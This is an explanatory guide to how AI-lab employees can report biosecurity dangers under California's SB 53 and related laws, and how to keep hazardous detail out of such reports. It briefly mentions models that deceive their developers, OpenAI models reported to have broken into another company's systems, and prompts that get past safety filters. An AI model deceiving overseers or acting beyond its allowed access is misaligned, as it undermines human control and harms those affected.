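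Another reason to report internally is that few public officials can judge whether a model's virology advice would work. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually sceptical.

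Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting does good. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for companies to publish their policies, cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and it may arise because well-run companies attract more reports. The study also provides little evidence about cases where the company's leaders are the problem.

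### What speaks against it

An internal report goes to people who work for the company whose release it might delay. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the whistleblower. In an example from outside biology, Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in written answers that he was told some studies of the company's products could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. He also described lawyers editing reports and limiting who could see them. A biosecurity team under similar control might never produce the evidence a whistleblower would need.

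Delay is a particular problem before a release. The company can release the model while truthfully stating in a monthly update that the investigation is continuing. If an employee files a concern just after a quarterly report to directors, almost three months could pass before the company has to tell the board about it.

A company may also be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify the author, but in a small biology team the report's content can be enough. If only four people saw a test result, there are few possible authors, and the company may remember which of them objected at the release meeting. Answering an investigator's follow-up questions can reveal more. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify authors, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly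 bar them from trying. Rechecking a result can also leave a record, since at least one company told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all internal use of its models and keeps the logs for at least 30 days.

Someone this easy to identify may gain little from anonymity. Reporting by name creates a record that managers knew who raised the concern, which could matter in a later retaliation case.

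Figures from securities cases suggest that reporting internally carries a risk of retaliation. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, involved people who had reported internally first. But most whistleblowers start internally, including about 75% of those behind successful SEC cases in 2021, so the 95% figure alone overstates the risk. The gap between the two figures still suggests some added risk, although they describe different groups of people. One likely reason is that an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern internally.

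### Choosing, and recognising that the channel has failed

AIWI suggests questions to ask before reporting internally, and the most useful one for a biological concern is whether senior management already knows. If an engineer discovers that a filter has stopped working, management probably doesn't know and has good reason to fix it. The engineer should tell the team that maintains the filter immediately. In the researcher's case, if managers have seen the result and published a denial anyway, they are unlikely to learn anything new from another internal report. It would mainly create a record and perhaps reach the board, so the case for going to the authorities at once is much stronger. When it isn't clear what management knows, the employee can report both internally and to the authorities.

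An internal channel can work even if the company and the employee still disagree at the end. Reviewers have done their job if they examine the test, explain why they give it less weight, and record their reasons. It is a bad sign if they close the case without looking at the evidence, or if the person who approved the release also decides the complaint. A missed monthly update is easy to spot and, for a covered employee using the SB 53 process, is itself a violation of the law. It is more serious if managers cancel a follow-up test, tell staff to stop writing down results, alter records, or put more effort into finding out who made the report than into checking it.

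The employee does not have to wait for any of these signs before reporting outside the company. OpenAI tells its staff that they can report to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company. How long to wait for the internal channel to respond depends mostly on who can already use the model. An employee might reasonably wait a few weeks for an answer about a model still in testing. If the public is already using the model and its safeguards are failing, even the first monthly update could come too late.

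## Reporting to the California Attorney General and other authorities

Whether the law protects an employee who reports outside the company depends on the concern and who receives the report. If the concern is a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects covered employees only when they tell the Attorney General or "a federal authority". If it is a violation of law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who tells a government or law enforcement agency. The table applies both rules to someone whose job is covered by California law.

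| Recipient | Does SB 53 protect a covered employee who reports a danger alone? | Does section 1102.5 protect any employee who reports a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes |
| Federal agency, such as the FBI | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear, but more likely for testimony to an inquiry |
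| New York Attorney General | No | Probably |
| EU AI Office | No | Unclear |
| Journalist or the public | Not explicitly | No |

### The California Attorney General

SB 53 lets covered employees use the California Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which serves workers in every industry. A notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations lists the number as 1-800-952-5225. SB 53 does not create a special form for AI reports. Employees can also report in writing, because the law protects a disclosure "to the Attorney General" without specifying a method. Luskin found it unclear whether that phrase means the state or the US Attorney General. The law's reference to the state hotline strongly suggests the state one, and the US Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

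Callers should not expect to reach a specialist. *Dropping a Dime in California*, a 2010 post on a corporate-law blog, reported that callers heard a recorded message. The service may have changed since then, but the legal duty behind it is modest. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*) requires the Attorney General to refer calls to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". It sets no deadline and gives callers no right to updates, whereas a large developer must give monthly updates to anyone who uses its internal process. California also has no obvious specialist agency to handle a report about a model that gives expert-level help with a restricted step. The researcher from the earlier example should therefore say at the start that the call concerns SB 53 and ask who will receive the information.

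The hotline statute imposes a limited duty of confidentiality, although LawAI writes that the external channels have no anonymity or confidentiality requirement. LawAI's statement is true of SB 53 itself. Under the hotline statute, the Attorney General and any agency that receives the referral must keep the information confidential "during the initial review of a call", including the identities of the caller and the employer. The duty applies to information that comes "through the whistleblower hotline", so it may not cover a letter or an email. The statute also does not specify what happens after the initial review.

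The law also does not guarantee anonymity. Callers can withhold their names, but the office may then be unable to ask them questions, and whoever wrote a report from a very small biology team may be identifiable anyway. It makes sense to phone first and ask how the office would protect a written report before deciding whether to send one.

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports. The state can therefore refuse if a journalist, a competitor or the developer itself asks for one. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety.

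Despite the exemption, the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The employee's identity is not among the listed considerations.

SB 53's exemption does not cover other employees' reports to the Attorney General. If the billing engineer reports the company's false statement under section 1102.5, the report could contain the same test results as the researcher's, but only the researcher's report has the specific exemption. The Public Records Act's older, general exemption for complaints to the Attorney General and records of the office's investigations would probably cover the engineer's report. Even so, it makes little sense to treat the two reports differently when they contain hazardous biological detail,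 which is equally dangerous in both.

From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed. It must omit anything that would compromise public safety or an employee's confidentiality. The first edition should give some idea of how much insiders use the channel, but if only a few people have used it, the office may have to leave out almost everything of interest to avoid identifying them. A low number would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff saw few dangers or that they were afraid to report them.

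### What the Attorney General can do with a report

The Attorney General's options depend heavily on whether the company has broken a law. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so a report of a false safety statement can lead directly to a lawsuit. If a report describes a danger but no violation, LawAI thinks the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene.

The California Attorney General's recent actions against OpenAI suggest that the office may not need an SB 53 violation to act. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. It sued the company in November. According to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the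 public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The headline of AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) suggests that public nuisance is one of the legal theories.

A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety, and a court can order the defendant to stop it. If the court accepts that theory, the Attorney General could use it against some dangers that do not violate SB 53. But the case is only weeks old, and it concerns models that had already broken into another company's systems. It would be harder to persuade a judge to act against a model that could help someone make a weapon but has not done so.

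Because the office can subpoena a company's records, the researcher can tell officials which test records exist and where to find them, without copying anything.

Officials must still be able to understand the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch reported that the Attorney General's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. That expert could compare an internal test with a published statement, but judging whether a model's virology advice would work takes a different kind of specialist. In comments on a California policy report, LawAI proposed a designated hotline or office for AI disclosures, partly so the state could handle sensitive material securely. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that an agency with the power to act on reports is as important as the protections themselves. California has given its Attorney General part of that power, but SB 53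 does not establish a specialist office.

### Why companies report incidents to a different office

Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, a frontier developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

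Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal that accepts confidential reports from the public and from developers. The person reporting gives the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and states whether it involved internal use of a model. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The public-records exemption covers incident reports from anyone. A billing engineer or a contracted red-teamer can use the portal, but doing so does not by itself protect them from retaliation.

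Most biological warnings do not belong in the OES portal because they are about harm that has not happened yet. A researcher's finding that a model could help someone make a weapon becomes a critical safety incident only if harm follows or the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk. LawAI calls it "perhaps unusual" that whistleblowers cannot send reports of catastrophic risk to OES. They can still report violations there, including a company's failure to report an incident, because section 1102.5 covers disclosures to any government agency.

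SB 53 does not explain why it divides the reports between two offices. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed in 2025, would have sent both kinds of report to the Attorney General. SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have done the same, according to the California Legislature's summary. The most likely reason for the change is that the offices do different jobs. An incident may call for an emergency response, while an insider's report may lead to a lawsuit, and the Attorney General already had a hotline for insiders.

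A drawback is that each office may hold only part of the evidence. OES could have a company's reassuring summary of its internal risks while the Attorney General has a researcher's test that contradicts it. SB 53 expressly lets the Attorney General share the researcher's report with other state agencies, but does not expressly let OES do the same with the company's summaries. OES must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 sets no such rule for whistleblowers' reports, even though they could contain more dangerous material. If the researcher knows that the company has sent OES a misleading summary, it is worth telling the Attorney General about it.

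### Which federal bodies count as an "authority"

SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" without defining the term. LawAI considers the wording broad on its face, and the act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Any federal agency with some responsibility for biological threats or AI should therefore qualify. Finding one that can do much about the danger is harder. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (September 2026) found no single federal law aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and no general federal system for reporting dangerous AI behaviour. LawAI also says that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

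The FBI most clearly meets the definition, because it is a law enforcement agency that investigates biological weapons crimes. It takes tips by phone and online, and is the obvious recipient if staff see a user apparently trying to make a weapon. Since that user may be breaking the law, section 1102.5 should protect any employee who reports them. The FBI is less suited to the researcher's concern, because releasing a model with weak safeguards is not obviously a federal crime and agents might have nothing to investigate.

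The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, is better placed to understand the researcher's result. It evaluates models for biological and other national-security risks, but it is not a regulator and has worked with developers mainly through voluntary agreements. A company could argue that CAISI is not an "authority" because it has no power over the company. That argument looks weak, given the instruction to read the act liberally, but a dismissed employee might have to rebut it in court.

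The status of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Homeland Security as federal authorities is harder to dispute. They could help assess a threat or prepare for an outbreak, but their powers were not designed for AI releases, and neither has an obvious way to make a developer withdraw a model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be more useful than any of these biological or security agencies for reporting a false safety statement. Merken and Scarcella explain that it can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted reports in October that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

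California's public-records exemption does not apply to documents that federal agencies hold. The federal Freedom of Information Act has its own exemptions, including ones for trade secrets and for information that could identify a confidential source in a law enforcement investigation. An employee should ask an agency what confidentiality it can offer before sharing details.

A covered employee who wants CAISI's expertise can reduce the legal uncertainty by also reporting to California's Attorney General, since SB 53 clearly protects that disclosure. Some uncertainty would remain, because the company could claim that it punished the employee only for the disclosure to CAISI. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not protect a report of danger from a federal laboratory's lawful use of a model, no matter who received it.

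Congress is the most doubtful case. It is a federal body with authority in the ordinary sense, and a liberal reading would favour including it, but an individual member cannot enforce the law against a developer. Luskin points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly protects disclosures to members of Congress, so a company could argue that California's legislators would have named them if they had meant to include them. Luskin and LawAI leave the question open.

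The employee's legal position is somewhat better if a congressional committee is holding an inquiry. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", and a committee arguably qualifies. But the section applies only if the employee suspects a violation of law. An employee who wants to warn a senator's office about a danger that breaks no law should get legal advice first.

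### New York, Illinois and the European Union

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure whistleblower portal. Anyone with relevant inside knowledge can use it anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. It is therefore more convenient than California's hotline for someone who wants to write without giving a name.

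New York Attorney General Letitia James's alert mentioned cybersecurity, economic and other safety risks but did not single out a company. Her office can already sue over fraud, hacking and privacy violations. It can also enforce New York's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027, unless federal law displaces it. The act requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

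*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025) explains that New York relies on its existing whistleblower statute, which covers contractors as well as employees and does not require the reported conduct to be illegal. A contracted red-teamer in New York could therefore have protection that a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco lacks. AIWI recommends the statute's public-danger standard as a model for AI whistleblower laws. Workers are generally expected to try to alert their employer before they go to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

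That protection does not automatically cover everyone who uses the portal. If the researcher works in San Francisco under a California contract, New York's statute may not apply. SB 53 would not cover the report either, because New York's Attorney General is neither California's Attorney General nor a federal authority. A report to New York that describes only a danger could therefore leave the researcher unprotected under both states' laws. The researcher should at least send the same concern to California's Attorney General.

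Illinois's counterpart to California's SB 53 is SB 315. *Trust but Verify* lists Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 has inspired a similar framework. An employee in Illinois should check with a lawyer whether SB 315's duties are in force and whom they cover before relying on it. Employees can also report danger under the state's general whistleblower law, which since January 2025 has protected those who tell a government agency, in good faith, that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

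The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, runs an online whistleblower tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for these models, including by demanding information, restricting a model's availability in the EU and fining its developer. Ganz and Koch suggested that US insiders might turn to the AI Office if they found no expert alternative at home. But the AI Office is not a federal authority under SB 53, and EU whistleblower law may offer little help to someone fired by a California employer. The AI Office is a stronger option for staff who work in the EU.

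### Going to the press

SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who takes a concern to a journalist or publishes it online. LawAI notes that this is true even when danger may be imminent. If a researcher reported to the Attorney General, heard nothing for two months, and saw the company prepare to release the model anyway, SB 53 would still protect the original report, but the researcher would have no clear protection for calling a reporter.

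In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly warned that powerful, uncontrolled future systems could cause human extinction, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 would not explicitly protect a similar letter about biological risk today, because it would be addressed to the public.

The Attorney General might not visibly respond to a confidential report for months, so some staff may still decide that going public is worth the legal risk. If an employer identified and punished someone for speaking to a reporter, that person could not rely on SB 53's protection for reports to the authorities and would need a different legal argument. Anyone considering going to the press can first speak in confidence to a lawyer, and AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who support AI whistleblowers for free.

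## Writing a report without spreading hazardous biological detail

A first report should contain no hazardous biological detail, whoever receives it. This means leaving out anything specific enough to help someone make, obtain, alter or release a dangerous pathogen, along with any prompts that draw such information from a model. An official needs enough information to open an investigation, and that rarely includes the model's dangerous answers. The employee can supply more detail later, in stages, to people who need it and can keep it secure.

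### What a report might contain

The nearest published guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which divides information from biological tests into what developers can publish, what they should share only within trusted networks, and what they should keep private. The forum, whose members are AI companies, wrote it for developers describing their own tests, but the same reasoning works for a whistleblower. The table applies that reasoning to five things a report might contain, starting with the least hazardous.

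| Content | What a recipient needs it for | What an attacker could gain from a leak | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that a danger exists | Opening a case and choosing who handles it | The name of a model worth trying | The first official to take the report |
| Test design and scores | Judging whether the result is sound | A rough idea of the model's ability, or more if the design describes an attack in full | An outline for the first official, the full design for a technical reader |
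| The category of help | Deciding whether the danger is serious enough for SB 53 | A hint about where to concentrate, which gets more useful as the category gets narrower | A broad category for the first official, the exact step for a biologist |
| The prompts | Reproducing the failure or repairing the safeguard | A working way to get the help | Only the people who will reproduce or repair it |
| The model's outputs | Judging whether the advice is correct and goes beyond public sources | The help itself | A biologist with secure storage, ideally where the company already keeps them |

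The category of help is the hardest of these to describe at the right level of detail. "The model helps with biology" is too vague to act on. A sentence that names the pathogen, the technique and the problem the model solved could save an attacker weeks of reading. "Expert-level help with a restricted step" gives an official the fact that matters under SB 53 while revealing very little that an attacker could use.

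Scores are mostly safe to include in a report. The Frontier Model Forum would normally let developers publish a model's accuracy, the participants' level of training and the study's limitations. It would restrict "fully specified threat models", which set out in detail how an attack might unfold. The researcher in the running example can therefore write that novices took part and how many succeeded, without describing the scenario they worked on.

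A prompt that gets past a filter loses much of its value once the developer fixes the filter, although a similar prompt may still work on another company's model. Correct instructions in a model's output remain dangerous after the fix. The forum suggests that details of a specific vulnerability could circulate more widely after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. That rule is reasonable for many prompts but bad for outputs.

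Hostile groups read technical material. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recall that al-Qaeda drew on scientific journals for an anthrax programme that never came to fruition. When research carries some disclosure risk, they recommend publishing the results without the methods or sensitive datasets. If the risk is major, they would share even the results only with people who need to know them.

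Details that are fairly harmless alone can also become hazardous together. The Frontier Model Forum would let trusted networks know that some model is exploitable, but would keep the model's name and the method of exploiting it in the private tier. A whistleblower has to name the model so that someone can investigate it, which makes the method the part to leave out.

The forum accepts government agencies as recipients in both restricted tiers, even though developers have an interest in rules that keep embarrassing findings private. It also notes that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The company in the running example made such a claim, so an official would have good reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

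### How detail escapes

Leaks often come from carelessness. In March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open on the web, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the publishing system made files public unless someone changed the setting. An employee working alone and under stress at home is at least as likely to miss a setting like that.

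| Route | How detail gets out | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Personal email and devices | Phones and laptops copy files and photos to cloud backups | Keep hazardous material off them entirely |
| Lawyers | A firm may keep notes on ordinary office systems and consult colleagues or outside experts | Describe only the category of help, and ask how the firm would protect anything more |
| Hotline staff | The person answering may write down or record everything the caller says | Give the claim only, and ask for a technical contact |
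| Onward referral | Every agency that receives the report makes another copy | Make the first report safe for any agency to read, and keep further detail in a separate document |
| Court filings and discovery | Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and the public can read most filings | Have the lawyer seek a protective order and permission to file under seal first |
| Hearings | A legislator may ask for an example during a live broadcast | Prepare an answer at the level of the category, and offer a closed session |
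| AI tools | The provider may keep the text, and an employer may read the logs of its own tools | Draft without AI, or paste in only what would be safe to publish |

Onward referral is the hardest to control. SB 53's public-records exemption stops outsiders from obtaining a covered employee's report on request, but officials can still forward it. One member of the expert panel that Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very difficult to control after it is given to the government, even on a need-to-know basis. This is one person's opinion, but the California Attorney General's broad power to share reports makes it plausible. A request not to forward a document may not bind anyone, so leaving out the dangerous material is safer because it works even if officials forward the report.

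Researchers can easily overlook that a report may end up in court, because that happens last. If the company fires the researcher and the researcher sues, the two sides may argue over whether there was reasonable cause for the report, and the report will probably become evidence. Researchers can test a first report by asking whether they would be comfortable with a lawyer reading it aloud in open court.

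Besides risking a leak, someone who asks the employer's own AI model to tidy up the draft may reveal the report to the company before the Attorney General has seen it.

### The procedure, step by step

The report should open by stating which model is involved, what kind of help it gives, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the public can use it now. The opening should also name the duty the company has breached, such as SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or the company's obligation to follow its own safety framework. If the company has broken no rule, a covered employee should state that the report concerns a specific and substantial danger and explain why the harm could reach SB 53's threshold.

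The next step is to point to the evidence without copying it, both to avoid spreading hazardous detail and because the law limits what documents an employee can take. A record number, the name of the system that holds the record and a date are usually enough for a subpoena. A number is safer than a file title, which may name the pathogen or technique. Describing the record's size and parts helps investigators notice if the company hands over only some of it. The employee should rely on what they already know from their work and not search other teams' files.

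Once an official asks for more, the employee can offer detail in stages, and only to a named reader. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, ties access to such tools to the level of risk, and the same principle suits evidence. The employee can reasonably ask for the reader's name, employer and training, and how they will use the information. The last question is the most useful, because the reader does not need detail that would not change any decision.

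After submitting the written report, the researcher would first discuss the test's design with someone who understands experiments. A biologist could then learn the exact step. If a question remains that only the model's answers can settle, the biologist could read them on the company's systems under a subpoena or an agreement. The prompts would be disclosed last, and only if someone intends to rerun the test or repair the safeguard.

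If the Attorney General's office wants an outside virologist's opinion, the office, rather than the employee, should send the virologist the material. SB 53 may not protect a covered employee who privately briefs a university scientist.

Everyone involved should agree on a secure transfer method before anyone shares a file. It is often best for the company to send the material directly to the investigators, so that the employee never holds a copy. If the employee has to hand something over, and a lawyer has confirmed that this is lawful, the recipient should provide the method, such as a meeting at a government office with the material on an encrypted drive and the password sent separately. They should also agree on where the recipient will store the material, who else can open it and when the recipient will destroy it.

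The employee should keep a record of who has seen what. Each entry should give the date, the person's name, the level of detail disclosed and whether that person may pass it on. The record should contain none of the hazardous detail, and it is sensible to have a lawyer hold it. The record narrows down the source of any leak and could help the employee answer an accusation of recklessness.

In an emergency, most of this can wait. An employee who sees a user apparently trying to make a weapon should contact the FBI immediately and give the account identifier and the reason for concern. Even then, the employee does not need to describe the conversation's contents in the first call, because the company can preserve the conversation and hand it over.

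### A sample report

The researcher in the running example might send the California Attorney General the letter below. The company, model, dates and figures are invented.

> **Report under California Labor Code section 1107.1 concerning Model M**
>
> I work on the biosecurity team at Example AI, where I assess whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. I am reporting as a covered employee under SB 53.
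>
> Example AI released Model M to the public on 2 November 2026. To my knowledge, training it took more than 10^26 computing operations. In a report published the same day, the company said its tests had found no expert-level help with biological weapons.
>
> I believe that statement is false. In a test I ran in October, Model M gave novices expert-level help with a restricted step while its safeguards were on. Of 20 novices using the model, 13 completed the task, compared with 2 of 20 using only web search. The test was on paper, not in a laboratory, and nobody has repeated it.
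>
> I believe the company has broken SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. I also believe the model creates a specific and substantial danger to public health. The help concerns an agent that could kill more than 50 people in a single incident, and the public can use the model now.
>
> The evidence is in the company's evaluation archive as record 0417, which has four parts: design, scores, prompts and answers. Two managers acknowledged the result on 26 October in message 0932 of the release review. I have not copied these records. Please require the company to preserve them.
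>
> I have deliberately left out the agent, the step, the prompts and the answers. Please do not ask me for them by phone or email. I can discuss the test's design with a technically qualified member of your staff and agree with you how a named biologist could examine the rest. If you refer this letter to another agency, please tell me which one.
>
> I reported this concern to the company's compliance office on 4 November. It has not yet told me whether it will correct the published report. You can reach me through my lawyer, whose details I have enclosed.

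An official could start following up on this letter by obtaining message 0932 and comparing it with the published report. The letter also admits the test's weaknesses, which makes it more credible and leaves fewer for the company to expose later.

The same precision makes the author easy to identify. A researcher who wanted to stay anonymous would have to remove the sentence about running the test, the mention of the compliance office and perhaps the message number. Investigators would then have less information. The billing engineer from the earlier example would write a shorter letter that cites section 1102.5 and reports only the false statement.

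### What earlier cases suggest

The best-known attempt to publish a biological finding while withholding its methods failed. In 2011 two research groups prepared papers on the transmission of H5N1 bird flu between mammals. On 21 November the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board, convened in 2005, had never before recommended such a restriction, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle, provided the government developed a way to share the rest, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

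Four months later the board changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish one revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the other after further changes. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought the second paper would directly enable misuse. Both sides still saw a critical need for a secure way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate reason to see them. Without one, the board's only realistic options were to publish the details to everyone or withhold them from people who might need them.

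An employee who promises "details on request" without knowing who could safely receive them has the same problem, which is why choosing a reader and a transfer method comes before sharing the material. But redaction should be much easier for a whistleblower than for the flu researchers. Health officials in many countries had a use for the H5N1 data, so withholding it had a real downside. Perhaps a handful of investigators need to see a model's answers, and the claim that a company lied about those answers is useful without the biological details.

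A mechanism like the one the board wanted appeared in 2025. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that the companies that make DNA to order would fail to recognise them. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the team worked in confidence for 10 months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the screening software, and delayed publication until the fixes were widely in use.

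The paper then appeared in *Science* without its most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds these in several tiers. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and those it approves sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The arrangement allows for declassifying material as risks fall and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft Research gave IBBIS an endowment to keep it running permanently.

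This is the best evidence that staged disclosure of biological information can work in practice, although it is recent and the account comes from one of its designers. A whistleblower is in a different position. These researchers controlled their own data, had a wealthy employer's support and were not accusing anyone, and the DNA companies wanted the fix. In the running example, the company under suspicion holds the evidence, and the researcher cannot appoint a neutral custodian for it. An official with subpoena power can achieve nearly the same thing by requiring the company to preserve the records and deciding who reads them.

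Microsoft Research borrowed the confidential phase from software security. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes. Many finders set a deadline, so the maker knows the flaw will become public even if no fix is ready.

A private warning with a deadline suits a failing safeguard, but publishing the details afterwards does not. Users can respond to a published software flaw by installing an update or switching the product off, but the public has no comparable defence against a pathogen. The fix may also be partial, because a developer can tighten a filter while the underlying ability stays in the model, and it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. When a deadline passes, the employee should therefore take the concern to another authority rather than publish the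 prompts.

AI companies' handling of cryptography in 2026 illustrates the choice between publishing and withholding. In July, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, which its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explained that the attacks did not affect any system in use. The companies withheld later discoveries from the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI about faster-than-expected progress on the mathematics behind encryption. This stayed secret for months.

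On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that newer "post-quantum" standards did not share these weaknesses, but withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings, so the government in effect received more information than the public.

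So far this appears to have kept the methods from spreading, but communication with the public went badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages from government and industry, in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Rumours and separate announcements also got mixed together, so the missing detail was not solely to blame. Still, a claim without detail leaves people to guess how serious the threat is. A whistleblower should therefore state which model is involved, whether the public can use it, and how strong the evidence is.

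The case also shows that evidence left with the company is only as safe as the company's security. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the cryptographic work from the labs. Keeping a second copy on the employee's laptop would not make the evidence safer.

The companies had advantages that a biosecurity whistleblower lacks. They were reporting their own discoveries to an agency with deep expertise in the subject, and a replacement for the weak cryptography already existed. The researcher would be contradicting an employer, probably to officials who have never assessed a virology test, and the failed safeguard would have no ready replacement.

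### Can anyone check a report that leaves out the details?

The amount of detail needed to check a report depends on which part of it is in doubt. A company could still call a report unverifiable because it omits hazardous biological detail, and a cautious official might agree.

Someone can check the false statement by comparing the company's records with what it published, which takes no biology. Checking whether the test was sound requires its design and scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that publishing evaluation results lets third parties examine the methods behind them. A statistician could ask how the researcher chose the novices, whether both groups had equal time and who graded the work, without seeing the model's answers.

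The objection is serious when the question is whether the model's advice was correct and went beyond public sources. Cryptography is again a useful comparison. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack on one of the July targets was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see whether it worked. The other result, a subtler speed-up, was harder to verify. A formal proof could help, but human experts might still have to check that it proved the right thing.

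Biological advice is closer to the second case, and in one respect worse, because fully testing it would mean doing the dangerous work, so investigators have to rely on expert judgement. A biologist can read the existing answers under controlled conditions, or government testers, such as those at CAISI, can put their own questions to the model. Several developers already share more about their tests with government testing bodies than they publish. If independent testers find the same ability, they confirm the claim without the employee handing over anything hazardous.

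Failing to find the reported problem would be weaker evidence than finding it, because the testers might have asked different questions, or the company might have changed the model or its filters since the original test. The report should therefore give the exact model version and the date of the original test, neither of which is hazardous.

Some reports may still stall because nobody at the receiving office is qualified to judge them. Attaching the model's answers would not help, because an official who cannot assess virology advice learns nothing from having it, and the advice could then leak from that office too. It would be better for the employee to ask the office to bring in a qualified reader, or to take the same report to a federal authority that has one.

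## Retaliation, confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Employees can lose their jobs even when they report carefully. If a frontier developer fires a covered employee for making a protected report, the employee can sue, and the result may depend on what each side has to prove.

### What the employee has to prove

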